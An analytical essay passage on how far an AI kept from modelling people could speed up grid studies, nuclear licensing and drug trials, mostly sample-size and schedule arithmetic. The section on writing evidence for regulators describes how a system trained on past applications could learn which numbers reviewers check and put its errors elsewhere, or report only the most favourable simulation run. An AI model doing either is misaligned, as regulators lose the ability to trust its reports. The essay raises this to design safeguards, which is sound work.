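A trial that needs 600 people and has 50 sites, each seeing four eligible patients a month, takes 12 months to recruit if a quarter of those patients agree to join.

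Only the last factor requires a prediction about what people will decide. The statistical methods above reduce the number of patients needed, and medical analysis can increase the number who are eligible. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* describes Trial Pathfinder, a program that used health records to simulate completed lung cancer trials with different entry rules. Some common rules, such as limits on certain laboratory results, barely affected the outcome, and relaxing the rules doubled the number of patients who could have joined. If the same share agreed to join, recruitment in the example would take six months instead of 12. A science-only AI could do this analysis under the default ban because it concerns patients' health, not their choices.

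If a trial needs 600 people to finish and 20% will drop out, it has to enrol 750. Other participants stay but don't take the drug. If a fifth of participants skip it entirely, the average effect falls by a fifth, and the trial needs about 1.56 times as many people (1/0.8²) to detect it. Yang notes that a simulated trial also needs assumptions about dropout and adherence.

A science-only AI can't forecast either figure, but people can supply both, much as engineers can supply the chance of an operator's mistake in a reactor study. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) uses a single proportion for dropout in its sample-size calculation. The AI could calculate the sample size for every dropout rate from 5% to 40%, and the trial's managers could choose which rate to use.

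Other companies do model the participants. Cognivia sells a model that looks for signs that someone is about to leave a trial. Cognivia's *New AI solution offers real-time peek* reports that the model flagged 93% of those who later dropped out of a diabetes trial. That figure is only the sensitivity, which would be 100% for a system that flagged every participant. But if the model works, staff could contact people before they leave. A science-only AI could not do this, and a system that learns what keeps people from quitting is fairly close to one that can persuade them.

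The placebo response, or how much people improve on a treatment with no active ingredient, is harder to separate. Ooghe and Branders (2023), in *What the FDA's Final Guidance on Covariates Means*, describe a Cognivia model that predicts it from personality traits, expectations, and physical measurements such as disease severity. *Report of similar placebo response* gives correlations of 0.45 to 0.60 between the predictions of a model of this kind and the placebo response in osteoarthritis trials. By the earlier formula, correlations that high with the outcome would remove 20–36% of the variance.

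A model that predicts placebo response is probably the most useful human model in trial design, and the ban would exclude it. Part of the benefit would remain because some predictors are physical. Wen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Response to Oral Administration in Osteoarthritis Clinical Trials*, combined 130 trials with 12,673 participants and found that the placebo response was associated with pain, stiffness and function at the start of the trial. A science-only AI could use those scores and leave out the questionnaires about personality and expectations. It could also use the average placebo response from earlier trials as a fixed number.

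### How the time divides

The share of time each stage takes varies greatly between diseases, and figures covering every stage are hard to find. In the following invented schedule for a phase 3 trial with a year of treatment, recruitment takes 12 of the 40 months from design to analysis, or 30%.

| Step | Months | Main kind of time | What a science-only AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the trial | 5 | Technical work, with some decisions about aims | Nearly all the calculations |
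| Start-up | 7 | Human-facing work: contracts, ethics approval and training | Supply technical documents |
| Recruitment | 12 | Human-facing work, and physical waiting for patients to fall ill | Reduce the number needed and widen eligibility |
| Treating and following the last patients | 12 | Physical waiting time | Find better surrogates |
| Checking and analysing the data | 4 | Technical work, with some waiting for hospitals | Most of it |
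| Preparing the application | 4 | Mostly technical work | Draft and check the documents |
| FDA review | 12 | Procedural clock, with technical work and a decision | Check the calculations |

The 12 months of review reflect the FDA's normal target to decide on a new drug within ten months of an initial 60-day check. For drugs that could be a major improvement, the target is six months after the check. As with the reactor review, faster analysis saves time only if the agency decides before its deadline.

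If about eight of the 56 months (14%) are technical work on the critical path, instant analysis would make the whole process only 1.17 times as fast. But good design can also shorten the remaining time. If an AI doubled the number of eligible patients and reduced the sample by 10%, recruitment would fall from 12 months to 5.4. Together with instant analysis, that would cut the 56 months to about 41, which is 1.35 times as fast. A reliable surrogate endpoint measured after three months of treatment instead of 12 would save nine more months, if regulators accepted it.

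These estimates of the savings are optimistic. A company may already have relaxed its entry rules, and regulators may want a larger trial or longer treatment to look for side effects. Hospitals would also have to find the extra patients and persuade them to join.

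## Technical tasks that depend on predictions about people

To calculate the size of a clinical trial, a statistician has to assume how many people will drop out. The energy cases also depend on forecasts of human behaviour, in calculations that otherwise involve only physics. These assumptions are implicit human models, and they are hard to avoid completely. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about the people who designed it.

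| Prediction | Could people supply a fixed number? | Could a separate system supply it? | What happens without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | Yes, or a range | Yes | The grid study can't run |
| Which power projects will withdraw | Only an average rate | Partly, from past withdrawals | The study runs, but restudies continue |
| Reactor operators' errors | Yes | Yes | The AI can still calculate the highest tolerable error rate |
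| What people want when they comment on a power line | No | Partly, if it can read text | Noise and wildlife studies still work, but nobody can answer the comments |
| Trial dropout | Yes | Yes | The AI can give a sample size for each possible rate |
| Placebo response | Only an average | Yes, even for individuals | The trial works but needs more people |

The toxicity and antibody cases raise only side questions, such as whether people might misuse a drug or how large an injection they will accept. Humans can answer these separately.

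A fixed number works well when the calculation needs only a total or an average, but it works badly for withdrawals. *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Xavier and Qiu, 2026) puts the average withdrawal rate at roughly seven in ten. In the earlier example with three nodes, the grid needs a second line only if both the solar farm and the wind farm stay. If each has a 30% chance of staying, independently of the other, the chance that both stay is 9%. If both developers already have permits and buyers, and each has a 90% chance of staying, the chance is 81%, but a calculation that uses the average rate would still give 9%.

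The AI also cannot solve every case for a large cluster. Ten projects can stay or leave in 1,024 combinations, and 50 projects in more than 1,000 trillion. People would have to choose which combinations to study, or estimate each project's chance of leaving and let the AI use those estimates to sample combinations at random.

### Solving the grid for several forecasts

Demand forecasts are easier to separate from the physics, although they have become more uncertain. PJM expects demand in its territory to grow by up to 70 GW by 2038, mainly because of data centres and other large customers. Forecasting whether a company will build a particular data centre requires a prediction about people. Planners already handle this uncertainty by studying several scenarios, and Gao and colleagues note that FERC's Order 1920 requires them to cover a broader range.

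Suppose the planners of the three-node network don't know whether a company will build a data centre at node B, where the wind farm is. They give the AI three forecasts of the data centre's demand: 0, 75 and 150 MW. For each forecast, the AI tries different amounts of sun and wind and removes each line in turn. Power plants in the city at C cover any shortfall, and each line can carry 100 MW.

| Data centre's demand | Heaviest flow on any line | When this happens | Does the grid need a second line from B to C? |
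|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 150 MW | Full sun and wind, with one of the city's two lines out | Yes |
| 75 MW | 90 MW | Full sun, with one of the solar farm's two lines out | No |
| 150 MW | 150 MW | No sun or wind, with one of the data centre's two lines out | Yes |

The grid needs the second line if the data centre is very large or is never built, but not if its demand is between 50 and 100 MW. The AI can find those limits without knowing why the forecasts differ. The planners then only have to judge how likely demand is to fall between them. If they think the chance is 30%, they can decide whether a 70% chance of needing the line justifies spending $30 million.

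This division of labour also limits what the AI learns about people. It could learn a good deal about people's routines from a year of hourly demand data, which contains 8,760 numbers, but almost nothing about them from three forecasts of one customer's demand.

Having planners supply the AI with forecasts works less well when people's behaviour depends on the AI's results. For example, a company may choose its site because the connection there is cheap. The planners then have to revise their forecasts after seeing the AI's results and run the study again. If they need four revisions and each takes two weeks, the project loses eight weeks, however fast the AI is.

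A separate forecasting system could make the revisions faster by sending the science-only AI only numbers. Strictly, this would break Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that systems with human models shouldn't help to specify the tasks, but a simple formula that predicts demand from the temperature and the day of the week poses little danger. A commenter on their post made a similar point about a police analyst who fits a statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. That model predicts something about people but is far from able to plan the perfect crime. A powerful general AI in the same role would be much more worrying, because it could choose its forecasts to influence the design.

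### Writing evidence that a regulator will accept

Applicants have to satisfy NRC staff, FDA reviewers or the officials who approve power lines, so they want to know what those regulators will accept. An AI can help by producing a correct analysis that states every input and assumption so the regulator can check it, or by writing a document that persuades the regulator partly through what it emphasises and leaves out.

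Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. Scores measure students' knowledge fairly well when students learn the material, but if they study past tests instead, scores measure how good they are at passing tests, and a very high score becomes weaker evidence of knowledge.

Some nuclear licensing tools draw on past applications. Microsoft's tool learned from "a huge trove of successful historical applications", according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft, US national lab tap AI to speed up nuclear power permitting* (2025). Microsoft describes using earlier permitting data to draft new documents for people to review, and estimates that this could cut the cost of compiling them by 25–75%. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) proposes using language models to help prepare new requests from previously approved ones, for example when a plant's owner wants to increase its power output, and to help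 answer the NRC's follow-up questions.

A system that learns from approved applications can learn what reviewers tend to miss as well as the standards they apply. There are also innocent reasons to study past applications, such as learning the required format. The Microsoft tool only assembles documents and does no technical analysis, according to Energy Connects' *Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory use AI to accelerate nuclear licensing*, so engineers still do the calculations.

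Suppose a report contains 1,000 numbers, ten of them wrong, and the regulator checks 50 at random. Each error has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the regulator finds at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Now suppose the regulator always checks the same 50 numbers, and past applicants took great care over those and less over the rest. A system that imitates their applications may get all 50 right and make its ten mistakes elsewhere, in which case the regulator will find none of them. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive the regulator.

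If independent software can recalculate all 1,000 numbers, the regulator will find the errors however much the AI knows about the reviewers. The audit argument is therefore much stronger against letting an AI write persuasive documents than against letting it do calculations. An AI can still mislead with correct calculations, for example by running 200 accident simulations with different assumptions and reporting only the one with the lowest temperature. To prevent this, people could set the assumptions in advance and require the AI to report every run.

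A science-only AI could then supply the calculations, the evidence for each claim and any unfavourable results, while people write the argument for approval.

The regulator's questions are harder to handle because the AI can learn from each one something about what the reviewers notice. If the applicant keeps revising the report until the questions stop, the process favours reports that raise no questions, whether or not they are correct. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from a system that models its reviewers directly. Engineers could weaken it further by rewriting each question as a plain calculation, such as the peak temperature with one air duct blocked, and not telling the AI who asked or why.

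Nuclear licensing involves repeated manual reviews and minor clerical corrections that can take years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *DOE AI accelerates licensing*. A science-only AI could avoid some rounds of review by catching clerical mistakes before filing, which doesn't require persuading the reviewers or knowing anything about them.

### Whether today's tools would pass the ban

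Power-flow solvers pass under all three readings because they solve equations and are not trained on human text. SUGAR, for example, uses methods that engineers developed to simulate circuits with billions of transistors, according to Enverus' *Accelerate Interconnection*.

Many newer tools add a general language model to a solver. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes one that carries out connection studies. Its language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads a request in ordinary English and chooses among 11 software tools. Physics programs check the power flows and the effects of losing equipment, then run further tests if necessary. The verdict depends on their results, and the language model explains it to the user. In 50 test scenarios on a network of 118 nodes, the model extracted the details of the request correctly every time but chose the right tool only 84% of the time.

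The solver does most of what a science-only AI would need to do. To find the largest plant that a node can accept, for example, Grid-Mind tests the middle of the possible range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. Narrowing a range of 500 MW to less than 1 MW takes nine studies, because 2⁹ is 512. The language model contributes nothing to this search. It also reads the request, but a form with four boxes could replace it there, since it extracts only the node, the plant's power, its type, and whether it connects through an inverter (the electronics that solar farms and batteries use).

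Replacing the language model is harder when the work is less routine. Gao and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory use one to write code for a grid solver, compare scenarios, suggest solutions and draft reports. They keep the solver because they consider language models unreliable at the mathematics, and they say they still need a fair test of the system against human experts. Argonne describes a separate system, GridMind, that also takes all its numerical results from tested tools. These tools make the numbers more trustworthy, but they don't remove what the language model has learned about people.

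General language models therefore fail even the least strict interpretation. A model that learned only from technical papers might meet it, if developers could check it. The table shows what would be lost under each interpretation.

| Tool or data | No models of minds | No data on behaviour either | No human-written text either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid and reactor simulations | Kept | Kept, if people supply demand and error rates | Kept |
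| Specialised toxicity and antibody models | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Records of hourly demand and trial dropout | Kept as data | Lost | Lost |
| Searching papers, standards and applications | Kept, if developers can build a suitable model | Kept on the same condition | Lost |
| Assistants that use general language models | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The two milder readings would hinder antibody design only a little, because most of the useful data there are sequences and measurements. The strictest would most hinder reactor licensing and power-line approval, where much of the evidence is in written documents. It would also rule out tools such as HyperQ, which PJM uses to check applications. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ can read an application of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, whereas such checks normally take weeks.

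A project could keep most of that saving by using an ordinary language model to extract the technical data and a science-only AI to do the studies. The project would then include a system that models people, but only in a limited role where staff can check each extracted number against the original page.

### Rohin Shah's objections and Garrabrant's replies

Shah objects to the ban on grounds of both oversight and usefulness. In a 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant discussed the difference between grading an AI's answers and commenting on its reasoning. Comments on reasoning help people guide the system but also teach it how people think. Shah suggested that these comments might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold (a figure Shah said was made up), compared with an increase of about 1% in a system for sales or marketing, which has to learn about people anyway.

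Without such comments, the AI has to discover how to reason largely by trial and error, and people may not understand the result. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger and was not sure which approach was riskier. The reply was that researchers should explore both approaches because they carry different kinds of risk, and that far fewer people were working on AI without human models.

Oversight probably suffers less in many deployment tasks than in general scientific research. Engineers can grade a power-flow calculation by its result alone. They would be less comfortable doing that when an AI decides which reactor accidents to analyse, because a missing accident doesn't show up as a wrong number.

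Shah set out the objection about usefulness in a comment on the original post. People have to give an AI enough information to pick out the behaviour they want, and each bit halves the possibilities. If a design involves 20 independent yes-or-no choices, there are about a million possible designs, and identifying one takes 20 answers. An AI that understands people can guess many of the answers, but a science-only AI needs people to supply them or some other basis for choosing.

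This problem is serious for a vague request such as "design a good city", but it matters less in fields where engineers have already turned what people want into exact standards. For example, Grid-Mind's default rules require voltages to stay within 5% of their normal level in ordinary operation and within 10% after equipment fails. A science-only AI can apply those limits without understanding why people want reliable power.

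Shah also doubted that developers could train an AI to reason well about science in general without having it learn from people. AlphaFold showed that this was possible for some tasks, but Shah thought that learning from human examples would usually be much easier. Garrabrant replied that theories of ideal decision-making might be as useful a guide as the way people decide. Developers might also turn engineering problems into precise mathematical ones that an AI could practise on, much as other programs practise Go, though Garrabrant admitted that this would be very hard. The tools described here favour Shah's view, because the most flexible ones use general language models, while those that comply with the ban do narrower jobs.

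Even a useful science-only AI would face competition from systems that model people. Shah argued that avoiding human models helps only if developers don't build the more useful systems before making them safe. A power company that could buy an ordinary AI assistant would need a reason to choose a more limited one. Still, Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which would allow its use for most of the technical work in the six cases.

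Other commenters doubted that any useful system could be free of human influence. One argued that nearly all practical concepts reflect human interests, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Someone replied on the same page that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, such as manipulation, not to remove every trace of people. The first commenter also warned that pressure to reduce human modelling might lead to systems that still model people in less visible ways. Developers can reduce that risk for demand, dropout and operator error by giving the AI clearly labelled figures, so that it has less reason to estimate them itself.

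## How much of the total time a science-only AI could remove

Each of the six cases covers one stage, but a power plant or a drug has to go through several in a row. Two longer examples add up the savings, one for a power plant from its request for a grid connection until it starts operating, and one for an antibody drug from its gene to its approval. On the assumptions below, instant analysis would cut the plant's five years by 15–45% and the drug's eleven years by 9–23%. An AI that kept bad drugs out of human trials could save considerably more time.

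### Why published durations can't simply be subtracted

Rand and colleagues found that plants completed in 2024 had typically taken 55 months from request to operation, and 35 months from signing an agreement to operation. The median time from request to agreement was about 30 months for projects of 20 MW or more, which is longer than the 20-month difference between those two figures.

These figures describe different groups of projects. More than half of the plants used to calculate the 55-month figure were in Texas, where connections are relatively quick. The data on the period after signing cover only 1,161 projects and include some very slow ones in California, where a typical solar plant built since 2018 took more than four years to start operating after it had an agreement. The 30-month figure also includes projects that signed an agreement but never operated.

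Subtracting one step's median from the median total can give the wrong median for the other step, even when all the figures come from the same projects. Suppose three projects take 10, 30 and 50 months to get an agreement, and then 50, 20 and 10 months to start operating. The median is 30 months for the first step and 20 months for the second. The totals are 60, 50 and 60 months, so the median total is 60 months. Subtracting 20 from 60 gives 40 months for the first step, 10 more than its actual median.

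Averages can also change because the mix of projects changes. Clinical trials took longer overall in 2025 although cancer trials enrolled patients faster, according to IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*, because cancer trials made up a larger share of those that finished enrolling. (IQVIA is a company that runs trials and sells data to the drug industry.)

For these reasons, each estimate below starts from a single total and divides it up by judgement. The low and high cases use low and high technical shares.

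### A power plant that needs a grid connection

Sixty months, or five years, is a reasonable total. Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives that figure as the median time in the queue in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 5.5 years for plants that started operating in 2025 and 4.8 years for those that started in the first half of 2026.

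| Kind of time | Low case (months) | High case (months) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 9 | 27 | Grid studies and some engineering |
| Physical waiting time | 24 | 18 | Equipment delivery and construction |
| Procedural clocks | 4 | 4 | Waiting for the study cycle to begin, and fixed decision periods |
| Human-facing work | 23 | 11 | Developers' decisions, negotiation, permits, financing and finding a buyer |
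| Total | 60 | 60 | |

The nine technical months in the low case roughly match MISO's schedule for its three study phases. The high case allows 24 months for studies, about as long as the manual study that SUGAR reproduced in 10 days, plus three months for engineering after the agreement. The other rows are guesses based on Rand and colleagues' finding that the long delays after signing in California came largely from finding buyers, obtaining permits and completing transmission lines.

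### An antibody drug

Clinical development took an average of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The figure, from IQVIA, covers all kinds of drugs. The estimate assumes that the 10-year average also holds for antibodies and runs from the first human trial to approval. Adding 12 months to get from the gene to the trial application, with the animal studies running alongside, gives a total of 132 months.

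| Kind of time | Low case (months) | High case (months) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 12 | 30 | Process development, trial design, data analysis and documents |
| Physical waiting time | 40 | 35 | Growing cells, and treating and following patients |
| Procedural clocks | 12 | 12 | The FDA's review |
| Human-facing work | 68 | 55 | Contracts, recruitment and decisions between trials |
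| Total | 132 | 132 | |

If one-seventh of the clinical period is technical work, as in the earlier phase 3 schedule, that work takes 17 months. Adding the two months of analysis in manufacturing gives a total of 19 months, which is between the two cases.

Recruitment is the main reason human-facing work takes up so much of the total. Enrolment averaged 16.3 months per trial in 2025, so it would take about 49 months across three trials in a row. The gaps between trials also grew by three months that year. During these gaps, companies study the results, decide whether to continue and prepare the next trial. Applied Clinical Trials suggests that AI could shorten the gaps by helping companies prepare earlier. A science-only AI could do the analysis, but the company would still have to decide whether to pay for the next trial.

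### What the speed-up formula gives

| Case | Technical share | Total if analysis is 10 times as fast | Total if analysis is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant, low | 15% | 51.9 months (1.16 times as fast) | 51 months (1.18 times) |
| Power plant, high | 45% | 35.7 months (1.68 times) | 33 months (1.82 times) |
| Antibody drug, low | 9% | 121.2 months (1.09 times) | 120 months (1.10 times) |
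| Antibody drug, high | 23% | 105 months (1.26 times) | 102 months (1.29 times) |

Going from a tenfold speed-up to an unlimited one saves at most three months in any of these cases. But when the analysis is instant, the time saved on the power plant differs by 18 months between its low and high technical shares.

The plant's high case also assumes that nothing else delays construction. Instant studies would bring the agreement forward from month 36 to month 12. If the developer couldn't get its permits before month 24, construction would wait for them, which would halve the 24-month saving.

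### The time that goes into failed drugs

The 132 months describe a drug that succeeds, but around 90% of projects that reach human trials fail, according to Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. Scannell is a researcher who studies the productivity of drug development and now runs a biotech company. If a company develops one candidate at a time and starts again after each failure, then

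expected time per approved drug = (average time spent on a candidate) / (chance that a candidate is approved)

In the following invented example, the stages add up to 132 months and one candidate in ten is approved.

| Stage | Length (months) | Share of candidates that reach it | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, animal studies and phase 1 | 36 | 100% | 50% |
| Phase 2 | 40 | 50% | 30% |
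| Phase 3 and review | 56 | 15% | 67% |

The average candidate takes 36 + (0.5 × 40) + (0.15 × 56) = 64.4 months, which is less than half of 132 months because most candidates fail early. Dividing by the 10% chance of approval gives 644 months, or almost 54 years of work per approved drug.

Suppose that better prediction doubles the pass rate in phase 2 to 60%. The chance of approval rises to 20%. The average time per candidate also rises, to 72.8 months, because more candidates reach phase 3. But the expected time per approved drug falls to 364 months, or about 30 years.

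| Change | Expected months per approved drug | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 644 | |
| Instant analysis, low technical share | 585 | 9% |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises from 50% to 75% | 524 | 19% |
| Instant analysis, high technical share | 498 | 23% |
| Phase 2 pass rate rises from 30% to 60% | 364 | 43% |

The rows for instant analysis are based on the assumption that technical work is spread evenly over the stages. Even with the high technical share, doing all the analysis instantly would save only about half as much time as doubling the phase 2 pass rate. The input that changes the result most is therefore the failure rate for drugs and the technical share for power plants.

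Patients wouldn't have to wait 54 years, because companies develop many candidates at once. If five start together, raising each one's chance of approval from 10% to 20% raises the chance that at least one is approved from 41% to 67%. But the successful candidate still takes 132 months. Better prediction makes a drug more likely to arrive at the end of that period, and more drugs can be developed with the same money and hospitals.

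### Whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often

So far, AI seems to have improved phase 1 results more than phase 2 results. The most careful comparison is in IQVIA's 2026 report on research trends. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a 75% success rate in phase 1 over the latest three years, substantially higher than similar programmes without AI. Their phase 2 success rate was about the same as the other programmes', and too few had finished phase 3 to compare.

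IQVIA included only programmes in which it could verify that AI had played a part, so the sample is small. Success rates across the whole industry didn't change. The small companies that use AI may also differ from the others in ways that affect their results, such as which diseases they choose.

Two other analyses had even less data. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group study of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. The molecules succeeded 80–90% of the time in phase 1, compared with a historical rate of about half, but their phase 2 success rate of about 40% was ordinary. The group concluded that the overall benefit was positive but modest. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a PitchBook analysis with a similar 40% rate in phase 2, but compares it with an industry average of 29%. AI-focused companies had completed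 only 10 trials by then. Even if all 10 were phase 2 trials and four succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The difference between the phases makes sense because safety, the main question in phase 1, depends a lot on the molecule's chemistry, whereas success in phase 2 depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. Most programmes in IQVIA's sample used AI to design a molecule for a target biologists already knew, so AI had little chance to correct a bad choice of target. Fewer used it to find new targets, and their results will be better evidence of whether AI can improve success in phase 2.

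If the 75% rate holds up and nothing else changes, the expected time per approved drug in the example falls by 19%. It would fall by less if some of the extra candidates that pass phase 1 are more likely to fail later.

AI has made the design step faster. BioSpace cites a survey report in which the company Insilico took 12 to 18 months to choose each of 22 candidates, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years. But this step comes before a working design exists, so speeding it up doesn't shorten the 132 months.

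### When cheaper analysis creates more work

If analysis takes less work, companies will probably start more projects, which will compete for whatever is still scarce, such as patients. Suppose the hospitals that treat a rare disease can enrol 400 patients a year. Four trials that need 200 patients each would take two years to fill. If faster design brings in four more drugs, filling all eight trials would take four years, and each trial could take longer than before even though designing it took less time.

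Scannell thinks something like this has already happened with cancer drugs. High prices attracted so much investment that many drug candidates are now aimed at a limited set of targets, which has arguably raised the failure rate. Scannell told Lubroth to expect similar "gold-rush economics" elsewhere if AI works as well as people hope, with much of the profit going to whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks.

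Grid queues face the same risk from speculative requests, but the latest figures show little sign of it. Interconnection.fyi counted 224 GW of new requests and 245 GW of withdrawals in the first half of 2026. Projects that withdrew had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025. Studies seem to be identifying bad projects earlier, so developers give up on them sooner.

### When a stage becomes unnecessary

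The formula assumes that every stage remains and only the analysis gets faster. But people can sometimes skip a stage. For example, a grid owner that puts new wires on existing towers doesn't need a new route.

Texas does something similar with grid connections. Its grid operator connects plants without first requiring all the upgrades they would need to run at full output at all times, and tells them to produce less when the lines are full. Rand and colleagues found that connection requests there took about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, compared with 35 months for a similar service in other regions. According to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Texas connects projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. The document also describes a bill that would make regional grid operators elsewhere offer a comparable option.

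Saving a year before the agreement would save more time than the power plant's low case does in total. But offering developers a more limited service isn't enough. Outside Texas, requests for such a service were not significantly faster than requests for a full one, so the way the operator handles them must matter too. A science-only AI could calculate how often a plant would have to reduce its output and how large a battery would make up for it, but people would have to agree to the new rules and decide who bears the risk of lost sales.

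### Amodei: decades of biology in 5 to 10 years

Some forecasts of AI's effect on science are far more optimistic than these estimates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2024 that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least 10 times as often, because a small number of people make most of them and many could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so an AI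 could work on them in parallel. But Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat some of them.

The crucial assumption for the later stages is that a very good drug could get from start to finish in about a year. A company could then complete several attempts in a decade, each using what it had learned from the last, whereas at 132 months per drug it couldn't complete even one.

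Amodei expects more effective drugs to speed up trials, arguing that many are slow today because the drugs barely work. The sample-size formula supports this, since a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. A 600-patient trial would need only 150, and recruitment would take three months instead of 12. A science-only AI could therefore shorten this human-facing work by designing better drugs, without modelling people.

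But a stronger effect doesn't shorten every part of a trial. Large trials also look for side effects, which a more effective drug can still have. Amodei says that the COVID-19 vaccines arguably should have been approved in about two months. For that to happen, the FDA would have had to drop its requirement for two months of safety data.

Amodei's AI would also have a wider role than a science-only system. It would direct human researchers and could help reform the trial system. These abilities matter more to the forecast for how quickly treatments reach patients than to the forecast for discovery.

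### Narayanan and Kapoor: diffusion over decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University distinguish between better AI methods, useful applications of those methods and widespread adoption. Each has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if AI methods improve very quickly.

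Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. The gains came after factory owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. They expect safety concerns to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

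They also argue that much new knowledge requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, and that societies probably won't and shouldn't allow such experiments to expand rapidly. So their forecast depends on the later stages staying about as slow as they are now. That fits the estimates above, in which recruiting, treating and following patients takes up most of the drug's time.

Their evidence on adoption is less relevant to a science-only AI. A hospital that adopts an AI diagnostic tool has to change how its staff work, but a doctor can prescribe an AI-designed antibody like any other drug. Amodei makes the related point that medicines generally reach patients once developed. Likewise, a solar farm's customers don't have to do anything differently because its grid study used AI. Experience with sepsis prediction is a better guide to how long regulators might take to trust an AI's safety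 calculations.

### Economic models with weak links

Some economists describe slow tasks as weak links, because each one limits what the others can achieve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of economic growth on this idea. For two tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, a simple version is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for the other, and weak links correspond to values below 1. If σ is 0.5, the equation becomes

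Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If each task produces 2 units, total output is 1. If the first task's output becomes infinite, total output rises only to 2. This has the same form as the speed-up formula with a technical share of one half.

In the full model, unlike in the speed-up formula, machines gradually take over more tasks, which produces more ideas and speeds up further automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in the past.

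They found that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private businesses in the United States would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, and a ban on human models would keep a science-only AI from doing many of the tasks that are not yet automated. Other AI systems could still do those tasks, or people could redesign the process to require fewer of them.

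Economists disagree about how much weak links limit growth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to this question.

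### Scannell: better predictions before more candidates

From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years, even though many laboratory techniques became hundreds or thousands of times more efficient. The number has been roughly flat since. Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the decline happened partly because predictive validity fell. Predictive validity is the correlation, ρ, between a candidate drug's score in a laboratory model of a disease and how well it works in people.

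A simplified version of their mathematics shows why ρ matters so much. If scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, then

expected quality of the best-scoring candidate = ρ × (its score)

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 on average. If ρ is 0.5, its expected quality is 1.62. Testing 10,000 candidates instead raises the best score to 3.85 and the expected quality to 1.93. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 while still testing 1,000 gives 1.94. A small improvement in the laboratory model is therefore worth as much as testing 10 times as many candidates.

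Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that testing a few hundred compounds in infected animals in the 1930s was a more productive way to find antibiotics than testing about 10 million against isolated bacterial targets around 2000. Better models can also make new treatments possible. Drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus became practical to develop only after scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells.

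On this view, the effect of a science-only AI depends on whether it raises ρ or only the number of candidates. Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster, and called the most optimistic forecasts for AI in drug development preposterous. But Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that first find a realistic model of the disease and then use AI to get more out of it. Amodei similarly hopes that AI will help scientists build animal and cell models that predict human results more accurately.

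It's hard to know when a disease model has improved, because companies test only the most promising drug candidates in patients and rarely learn whether the ones they rejected would have worked. A science-only AI could propose a better model of Alzheimer's disease within days, but finding out whether the model predicts what happens in patients could take years of trials.
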